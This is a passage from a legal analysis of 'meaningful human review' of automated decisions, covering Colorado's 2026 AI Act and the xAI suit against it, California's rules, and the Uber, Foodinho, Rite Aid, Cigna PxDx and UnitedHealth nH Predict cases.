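This standard addresses sham oversight more directly than the presumption does, because a deployer that provides a sham review breaks the law. The requirement to consider primary evidence is especially useful because a reviewer can't meet it by comparing a rejected tenant's score with a summary from the same software, without looking at the payslips or rental history. It is harder to tell from a single file whether a reviewer "defaulted" to the output, because a reviewer who agrees with a correct score after checking it leaves the same result as one who never questioned it.

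The statutory definition does not mention time for the review. The 45-day limit controls how long the applicant waits, and a reviewer with several hundred requests could meet it by spending a minute on each. As under the European and British rules, a claimant would have to argue that the requirement to consider the evidence implies enough time to do so. The Act also requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets a deployer argue that review would cost too much, much as a negligence defendant argues that a precaution would be too burdensome.

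A deployer also takes a risk if it exaggerates what its reviewers did. The August draft would have required the disclosure after an adverse decision to describe accurately the roles of the software and any human reviewers. One of its model disclosures tells an employee that two people reviewed the decision not to promote her. That statement would be inaccurate if the two had only clicked to approve a list.

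### Enforcement and the allocation of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the Senate amended on 6 May, classes a violation as a deceptive trade practice and allows only the Attorney General to enforce its requirements. If the Attorney General thinks a deployer can cure a violation, the deployer gets 60 days to do so before facing a lawsuit. The Attorney General need not offer that period for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires at the start of 2030.

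A cure may do little for the person who complained. A company can train its reviewers and repeat the defective reviews within 60 days, but by then it may have filled the job or let the flat to someone else. The Act creates no new private right to sue for that loss, but it preserves existing rights and remedies, and complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law.

The May text also divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in lawsuits alleging unlawful discrimination under state law. The developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.

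Suppose a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, and the developer has instructed employers to check every rejection. An employer that gives its recruiters no time to check is itself at fault, and the instructions would help the developer prove it. But if the tool itself discriminates, the developer shares the fault, because the employer was using it for its intended purpose. The May text voids any indemnity that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory conduct, though both can still buy insurance.

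These provisions do not govern ordinary negligence claims, where Colorado's general law on civil liability already makes most defendants pay only their own share of the damages.

### The xAI lawsuit and the current position

The Attorney General cannot yet enforce any of this. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 law. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports that xAI relied on free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate trade. xAI argued that the law's algorithmic discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

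A magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the 2024 Act on 27 April, with both sides' agreement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the Attorney General from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers the new law, because it applies to any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same legislative session.

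The order's wording gives deployers more than the pause in enforcement that commentators describe. It protects them based on when a violation occurs. If a deployer carried out a sham review in January 2027 and the court had not yet ruled, the Attorney General could never pursue that violation unless the court changed the order. The order binds only the Attorney General and does not stop private lawsuits under existing law.

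xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. If the adoption on 19 November counts, the deadline is 17 December 2026. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, in which case the 28 days had not begun. The new Act no longer contains the duty of reasonable care that was part of the law xAI attacked, and the order lets the company amend its complaint.

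### Objections from business and privacy groups

Business groups objected to the timetable and to the breadth of the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. The Attorney General had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that this policy would not bind later enforcement decisions. Crenshaw also objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The court's order has since made the timetable less urgent, but it does not address the complaint about cost.

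The Chamber also wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute. Lenders had made a related argument about the August draft, which offered two definitions of a trivial factor. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) warned that the broader one would capture nearly every model output involved in a credit decision, even where independent factors had determined the result. The lenders preferred a definition under which an output could be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

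This objection has some force, because the Act requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score without being affected by it. But the May text expressly allows the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, and a deployer can rebut this one. Without the presumption, an applicant or a regulator would have to prove what a manager was thinking, using notes and workload figures that the employer holds. The presumption therefore seems reasonable, provided that the state accepts ordinary records as enough to rebut it.

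The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged the state to adopt stronger rules. EPIC's counsel also testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

### California's test of human involvement

Another industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. CCIA (2026) pointed out that California's privacy regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must comply with those regulations from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's Act takes effect.

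Under California's regulations, technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that meets all three conditions is outside the regulations, even if the software's score influenced the result.

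The same hiring decision can therefore fall under Colorado's rules but not California's. The manager in Colorado's example, who interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores, would probably satisfy California's test, but the employer would still have to rebut Colorado's presumption. If the manager took the top name without looking further, as in the variant, the employer would fail California's test and could not rebut Colorado's presumption.

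| | Rebutting Colorado's presumption | Colorado's review after a refusal | California's human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Expertise in the subject | Training to conduct the review | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Time | Time reasonably necessary | No express requirement in the Act | No express requirement among the three conditions |
| Information | Substantial information besides the output | Primary evidence and an explanation of the output | The output and other relevant information |
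| Authority | Authority to conduct an independent review | Power to approve, modify or override | Power to make or change the decision |

California's second condition also implies some time for analysis. A business could still claim that its staff analyse every file, and Zweifel-Keegan describes no presumption like Colorado's that would require the business to prove it. Colorado's approach is better suited to exposing sham reviews because the deployer has to produce the evidence.

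California's regulations also reach fewer organisations. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size limit and includes non-profit organisations. It also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's list of significant decisions omits.

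Where the California regulations apply, a business generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or offer them an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include systems that only assess an applicant's ability to perform and that work for this purpose without unlawful discrimination. From 1 July 2027, a separate California statute, Senate Bill 947, covers automated systems used in employee discipline and dismissal.

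### Whether a breach could prove negligence

American courts sometimes treat breach of a statute as breach of the duty of care, a doctrine called negligence per se. The claimant then does not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable organisation would have behaved differently, because the legislature has already decided what reasonable conduct requires. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car struck a buggy travelling after dark without the lights required by law. New York's highest court held that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself, but treated whether it had contributed to the collision as a separate question.

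Under the Third Restatement, the claimant must belong to the group the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The English case of *Gorris v Scott* (1874) illustrates the second condition. A shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and waves washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer could not use the breach to recover the loss, because the pens were meant to stop disease spreading. States also differ on the effect of a breach. Some treat it as conclusive proof of negligence unless the defendant has an excuse, some as a presumption of negligence, and others only as evidence.

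The Colorado Act is a poor basis for such a claim. The Act allows software to refuse a loan without human involvement, so a deployer does not breach it when an employee refuses one after glancing at a score for 20 seconds. The claimant would need to rely on a later breach, such as having an untrained person carry out a review that the claimant requested. That would be a clear violation, but the resulting loss would usually be financial, and negligence law often excludes financial loss.

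A deployer would also argue that the legislature gave enforcement of the Act exclusively to the Attorney General, and that negligence per se would let private claimants enforce it indirectly. A claimant could answer that negligence is an existing remedy, which the Act expressly preserves. Both readings are arguable, but the deployer's is more persuasive because the legislature deliberately replaced a duty of reasonable care with duties to inform people and reconsider decisions.

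Negligence per se would be most useful where a bad review causes physical injury, and the Act largely excludes those cases. The May text exempts hospitals, health plans and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except for decisions about employment and some disclosures about financial assistance. It also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms counts as complying with the Act in its insurance business.

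Basing a negligence claim on the breach of a statute is even harder in California. Under the state's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence from such a breach only in cases of death or injury to a person or property, and a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person trying to obey the law would have. The state's privacy statute, under which the regulator made the rules on automated decisions, also bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private right of action under another law. Senate Bill 947 is not part of that statute, but the Evidence Code's limit on the type of injury would still be an obstacle, because a worker who loses a job mainly loses income.

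The requirements in both states apply only from 2027, so no court has yet decided whether they can support negligence per se. A claimant has a better chance of using them as evidence in an ordinary negligence case, like the European and British rules. A deployer can object that Colorado's definition of meaningful human review applies only to reviews after a refusal. That objection will be harder to make if the deployer has already told the Attorney General, to escape the Act, that its staff had the time and authority to reach their own decisions.

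## Regulators and courts that looked behind a claim of human review

No authority has yet applied Colorado's presumption, but European courts and regulators have examined claims of human review for several years. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the ride-hailing company Uber's dismissal of four drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that two employees had agreed to each dismissal. In only one of the four cases did the court accept that a person had really made the decision.

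### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber used software to look for patterns that suggested fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that Uber accused some drivers of posing as their own passengers to collect cancellation fees. It accused others of manipulating the app to see which rides paid best before accepting them. Uber messaged each of the four drivers to say it had permanently closed their account. They sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that software alone had dismissed them, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

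Uber replied that the software only produced a signal, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's information, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. As described, this procedure was much stronger than the one in the Polish job centres, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful human intervention. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process (EU Law Analysis, 2021), so the court had little reason to question it.

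The appeal court examined what the reviewers had done and concluded that their work was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that the reviewers had contacted three of the drivers or let them respond. The messages to those three drivers did not say what they had done wrong. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's remark that Uber had also left the reviewers' "qualifications and level of knowledge" unclear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber's privacy statement did not help its case because it told users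 that the company made automated decisions when it deactivated accounts for fraud, as Biber (2024) points out in *Between Humans and Machines*.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, and a court can verify that it took place, though a hurried employee can still ignore the answers.

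The court also mentioned that the team worked in Kraków, which mattered because the reviewers had apparently never spoken to the people they were dismissing. The location alone is weak evidence, because an employee in Poland can read a trip record as well as one in London. Uber could have strengthened its case by showing how long the reviews took or how often the team rejected a fraud signal.

Uber lost because it held the evidence about its reviewers but did not produce enough of it. The court did not need to find that the reviewers had approved dismissals without reading the files, or that the three drivers were innocent. Colorado's presumption would have a similar effect. After the judgment, Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions, and stressed that the rulings concerned a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

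### An explanation instead of damages

The court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had taken into account and roughly how much weight each carried, so that they could understand the decisions. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that withholding everything was disproportionate. According to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber had two months to comply and faced daily penalties of several thousand euros if it did not.

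The fourth driver did not get an explanation either. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), shows that the court read the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic narrowly, as covering only solely automated decisions. A company that can show real human involvement therefore avoids both the duty to explain and the restrictions in Article 22. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes. The narrow reading is a particular problem for people who suspect sham oversight, because they must establish that the reviewer contributed nothing before they can get the explanation they need to find that out.

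Uber then sent two of the drivers more information about the human review that the appeal court had already discounted, and argued again that the dismissals were not automated. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that the District Court rejected this argument in October 2023. Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in accumulated penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. The judge declined to cap the amount. The penalties were meant to make Uber obey the order and did not depend on the drivers' losses.

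In two other judgments on the same day, the appeal court considered automated systems that allocate rides and set pay at Uber and its competitor Ola. It decided that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affects drivers significantly, disagreeing with the District Court. It reasoned similarly about pay, because each fare has financial consequences and together the fares determine a driver's income. No company could afford to have an employee properly review every fare, so for decisions this small and frequent, a company will usually have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions.

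### The Dutch fine for automatic deactivations

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights group took the complaints to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Dutch authority.

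Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, dates the decision to 17 August 2026. The regulator found that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for fraud, for example because a driver had apparently taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. The systems also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed some of them. Suspended drivers could earn nothing through Uber. The regulator found that Uber committed a second breach by not telling drivers enough about these automated decisions.

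CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, attributes the main breach to "the complete absence of human intervention". Because nobody had intervened in the decisions it penalised, the authority did not have to say how much training or time a reviewer needs. The decision therefore shows the penalty for having no review more than how courts will test a weak one. A deployer whose staff do review decisions, but in a hurry, will learn more from the Amsterdam judgment, although that case cost Uber much less.

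Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

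These replies do not fully answer the case on temporary suspensions. A review before a permanent closure does not restore the income a driver lost while suspended, so Uber would do better to argue that a short suspension is not significant enough to fall under Article 22. On low ratings, Uber and the authority disagree about what happened. If Uber proves on appeal that an employee looked at those files, the judges may have to decide whether that review was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court did. The figure of 126 is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers a single year and leaves out every driver whom the software suspended temporarily.

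The authority based its calculation of the fine on Uber's turnover rather than an amount per driver, though the number of drivers also bears on the fine's size. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts Uber's turnover at about €44.5 billion for 2025. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that, less than half of the 4 per cent maximum. It covers both breaches, and the authority has not said how much it imposed for each.

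Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions for automated decisions, and stating that a company may automate a decision even when a person could take it. In PPC Land's view, Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under that text. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has ended the practices at issue.

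### Foodinho's missing route to a person

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had dealt with a similar system five years earlier. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, scored its roughly 19,000 riders on factors including customer feedback and work at busy times. Riders with higher scores could book shifts before the others, so a low score could leave a rider with less work. The Garante fined the company €2.6 million in June 2021.

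The Garante decided that Foodinho's scoring fell under Article 22, which the company had disputed. It accepted that Foodinho could automate decisions to perform its contracts with riders, but the company had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or challenge decisions, which the GDPR requires in such cases. Foodinho had also done too little to check that its scores were accurate, or to prevent customers' ratings from leading to discrimination.

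The Garante gave Foodinho 60 days to start correcting these breaches and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms. A Milan court later annulled the fine as excessive, but Italy's Court of Cassation set that ruling aside in September 2023.

A second investigation followed the death of a rider in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. The day after the accident, Foodinho sent the rider an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms and conditions. The Garante looked into the whole platform, which by then had more than 35,000 riders, and fined the company €5 million in November 2024. It found that Foodinho still made automated decisions about scores, assignments and account blocks without letting riders obtain human intervention or contest the result. It ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages, provide those safeguards and regularly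 check its algorithms' accuracy. It also ordered the company to stop using riders' facial data to verify their identity.

Foodinho's breach concerned what happened after a decision. A company like Foodinho can let software decide first and employ people only to hear objections. It may need far fewer reviewers than a company that claims to review everything, and can give each reviewer more time. The arrangement works only if riders know they can object and the person who answers can reverse the decision.

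### Rite Aid's face-recognition alerts

The Uber and Foodinho cases concerned decisions in which people did too little. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Rite Aid's employees did act on the software's output, but the FTC alleged that nobody had prepared them to judge it.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor stills from security cameras or photographs from employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to an image, it alerted staff, who might follow the person around the shop, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC alleged thousands of false matches. In one incident,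 staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, the software generated more than 900 alerts for the same person in five days, at more than 130 shops across the country.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not trained staff adequately, including about false matches, and that the alerts did not show the software's confidence score. Employees had the authority to confront a customer, but too little training and information to know when not to. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, did not enforce its own standards for image quality, and did not track how often the alerts were wrong. Even an employee who knew that face recognition sometimes fails would have struggled to compare a customer with a blurred photograph.

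Rite Aid settled without a trial. It said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, which it described as a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended more than three years earlier. No court therefore decided whether the training was inadequate, and there was no judgment to appeal. The order banned the company from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to:

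- delete the images and any models or algorithms it had developed from them;
- notify people when it entered them in a similar biometric database, or took action against them because of an alert;
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing; and
- before using any other automated biometric security system, set up a programme to test it, train the staff who operate it and monitor its errors.

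The order required Rite Aid to stop using such a system if it could not control the risks. It imposed no fine and awarded the customers no compensation. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order had little time to influence how the company trained its staff.

Other companies can infer from the order what the FTC expects, though it has less authority than a contested judgment. It requires testing and error monitoring as well as staff training. This is sensible because training alone would have left employees using a system whose error rate nobody knew.

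### Acting without proof of an individual loss

None of these authorities had to establish but-for causation for a particular person. The Dutch authority did not ask whether a suspended driver would have kept working if an employee had looked at the file first, and the Garante did not have to show that a rider would have won an appeal. The FTC Act requires the American regulator to show that an unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, but the regulator can show this from the practice as a whole, without proving that better training would have prevented the search of a particular customer.

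This lets regulators act where a negligence claim would probably fail, as it might for a driver who lost only a week's income. The regulator can also demand evidence that the driver cannot easily get. But anyone seeking compensation has to address a question the regulator could skip, which is whether a competent reviewer would have decided differently. A driver whom Uber suspended for a detour around a closed road could probably show this, but one with persistently low ratings might have lost the account anyway.

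Two groups are seeking compensation for large numbers of drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French complainants, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action after the fine. In a separate Dutch action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It relies on a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in its data earned less per hour as a result, with an average fall in income of €7,508 a year. Even if a court finds a breach of Article 22, Uber can contest that estimate, and the drivers will have to show that they would have earned more if the decisions had been lawful.

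European data protection authorities plan to examine recruitment in a joint action in 2027. The European Data Protection Board coordinates such actions, while national authorities question organisations or open formal investigations in their own countries. Recruitment is a good subject because rejected applicants seldom learn how the decision was made, but an authority can ask the employer who read each application and for how long.

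## American lawsuits over automated refusals by insurers and a state agency

People who sue for their own losses usually have to prove what a competent reviewer would have decided, which the regulators that acted against Uber, Foodinho and Rite Aid did not have to do. In the United States, patients have sued the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, and unemployed workers have sued over a fraud-detection system in Michigan. All three disputes concern software that allegedly refused or took back money with little human judgement, but ordinary negligence has played almost no part in them.

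Neither insurance case has reached trial, and the main rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead. At that stage an American judge generally assumes that the claimants' allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. The parties still dispute what the insurers' employees did.

### Cigna's promise of a medical director

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two do not match under Cigna's coverage policies, the system marks the treatment as medically unnecessary, and a doctor employed by Cigna signs the refusal. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the doctors signed refusals without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former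 Cigna doctor told the reporters.

Four months later, patients sued. Their lawyers (Danas, Clarkson, Ozari and colleagues, 2024) took the central figures in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* from the ProPublica article. They allege that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. The lawyers also allege that doctors signed refusals in batches, and that Cigna knew only about 0.2 per cent of patients would appeal. The 0.2 per cent figure comes from a study of plans sold on public insurance marketplaces, so it is weak evidence about the workplace plans in this case.

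The sums at stake for each patient can be small. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first-named claimant, faced a $198 bill for an ultrasound scan that her doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, so the patients brought a proposed class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The patients made three claims. Two, for unpaid benefits and breach of fiduciary duty, were under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefit plans. The third was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let the fiduciary claim proceed for three of the six patients and the unfair competition claim for two (*Order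 Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

The fiduciary claim depends on the patients' allegation that Cigna's plans promised that "a Medical Director" would determine whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that the complaint itself described doctors using PxDx to refuse payment, so doctors were making the decisions. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation, but Drozd held that, even assuming Cigna was entitled to that deference, its interpretation conflicted with the plans' plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

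In this part of the ruling, the court read the plan as requiring a doctor to make the determination, so a doctor's formal control over the software is not enough. That reading does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. Cigna can still win on the facts if it proves that its doctors considered each refusal and decided for themselves.

Review time did matter to the unfair competition claim. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Cigna again argued that its doctors made the decisions. Drozd answered that, on the facts alleged, the doctors "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" in an average of 1.2 seconds. Neither the California provision nor Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act mentions time. Drozd's reasoning shows how a court can infer a need for time from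 a rule about who must decide, although the allegations were unproven.

### The Cigna claims that failed

Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits. To recover a benefit under ERISA, a patient must identify the plan term that covers the treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy that appeared to support her scan, but the policy was a set of guidelines for handling claims, not the plan itself. The others relied on a general promise to pay for covered services. Drozd allowed the patients to amend their complaint, but they chose to continue without doing so.

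The patients therefore failed when they had to show that Cigna owed them money, but succeeded when they only had to show that it had not decided in the way it promised. Drozd noted that a court can order an insurer to reprocess a claim if it applied the wrong standard and the patient might be entitled to benefits under the right one, but these patients had not requested that. This intermediate remedy would resemble the usual result of judicial review.

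Three of the patients, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their fiduciary and unfair competition claims because they could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their bills. A Cigna medical officer declared under penalty of perjury that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients believed that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence to contradict the declaration.

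According to the complaint, Randall Rentsch received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim. Drozd held that this letter had given him enough information to investigate, so his unfair competition claim was too late. His benefits claim had also missed his plan's deadline. His fiduciary claim survived because the relevant ERISA deadline can depend on what a person actually knew, and Rentsch said he had learned about PxDx only from the 2023 article. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) has since denied sending the 2016 letter.

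Under these rulings, a patient who gets no letter will find it hard to prove that software made the decision, but a letter may start the deadline for suing before the patient understands what the letter means. A duty to disclose automated decisions clearly, like Colorado's, would help with both problems.

The surviving fiduciary claim could at least lead to an injunction changing how Cigna reviews bills. The patients also want Cigna to give up money it gained from the practice, but Drozd did not need to decide whether they can have it.

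### Cigna's defence and the timetable to trial

Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it used the process to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. It set out a fuller defence in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which lawyers for each side summarised their case. Cigna says there that PxDx speeds up approvals and sends doubtful bills to medical directors, who look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approve a refusal only if they agree that the treatment was unnecessary. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, and points out that the ProPublica article itself described PxDx as a way to "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny".

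Even on Cigna's account, the medical director may not open the patient's file. That may be reasonable if a policy excludes a test for a particular diagnosis and nothing in the file could change the result, but it is harder to defend if the doctor's notes would have shown why this patient needed the test. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a refusal on appeal if they received that information, but the patient then has to supply what a fuller initial review might have found.

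Cigna will also argue that the case is unsuitable for a class action. Each treatment has its own coverage policy, only some patients appealed, and patients who used doctors in Cigna's network should not have received a bill for the refused amount. The patients reply that one common practice affected them all. That argument is better suited to deciding whether Cigna broke its promise than to deciding how much each person lost.

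The case was still being prepared for trial in late 2026. Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar class action in Connecticut. The stipulation names only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs, which would leave Dababneh as the only plaintiff with an unfair competition claim. Subject to the judge's approval, the two sides agreed that the patients would file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

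### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The UnitedHealth case concerns human operators' authority to intervene more than the time they had to do so. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. When a member leaves hospital but still needs care in a nursing facility, the plan decides how long it will pay. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long the patient would need to stay.

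Ten patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth used a faulty program, nH Predict, to cut off this care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. They say managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the program projected, and disciplined those who did not. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If this is true, an employee could have had ample time to assess a patient and still have been unable to act on the assessment. The Polish counsellors whose managers discouraged overrides were in a similar position.

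UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes the explanation that the tool is "used as a guide" to inform providers, families and other caregivers about the care a patient may need. This resembles SCHUFA's argument that it had only supplied a score. A target of 1 per cent would be strong evidence against UnitedHealth's position, because people who have to match a prediction cannot treat it as only a guide.

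AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* lists the patients' state-law claims, which include breach of contract, unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence per se and unfair insurance practices. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the claims under the doctrine of preemption, by which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Medicare Act has a particularly broad preemption clause for Medicare Advantage plans.

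On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the claims against it (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Federal law preempted most of the claims because they would have required the court to assess UnitedHealth's conduct against standards that Medicare law already sets. The negligence claim was among those dismissed, according to an insurance news service (Hilton, *Minnesota judge*, 2025).

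Two claims survived, both based on contract. One alleged that UnitedHealth had broken the agreement, and the other relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other party of what a contract promised. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims. Tunheim could compare UnitedHealth's conduct with those documents without applying Medicare's standards. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) reports that he also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's internal appeals, which the law normally requires.

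UnitedHealth's lawyer, Pappas (2025), asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification. Tunheim refused to reconsider but clarified that the patients could sue only for breaches of the coverage documents. They can therefore argue that software made a decision UnitedHealth had reserved for a physician. They will find it harder to argue that the decision was medically unsound, unless the documents promised a particular standard of care.

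### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth then proposed to limit the first stage of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients, and to seek judgment on that question before disclosing anything about the wider practice. After the court refused, the patients asked for documents on seven subjects. A magistrate judge ruled on their requests on 9 March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

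| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its makers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions; the developers' names | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims; evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
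| Supervision | Records of its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict; government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and the savings it expected | Company-wide revenue and profits |

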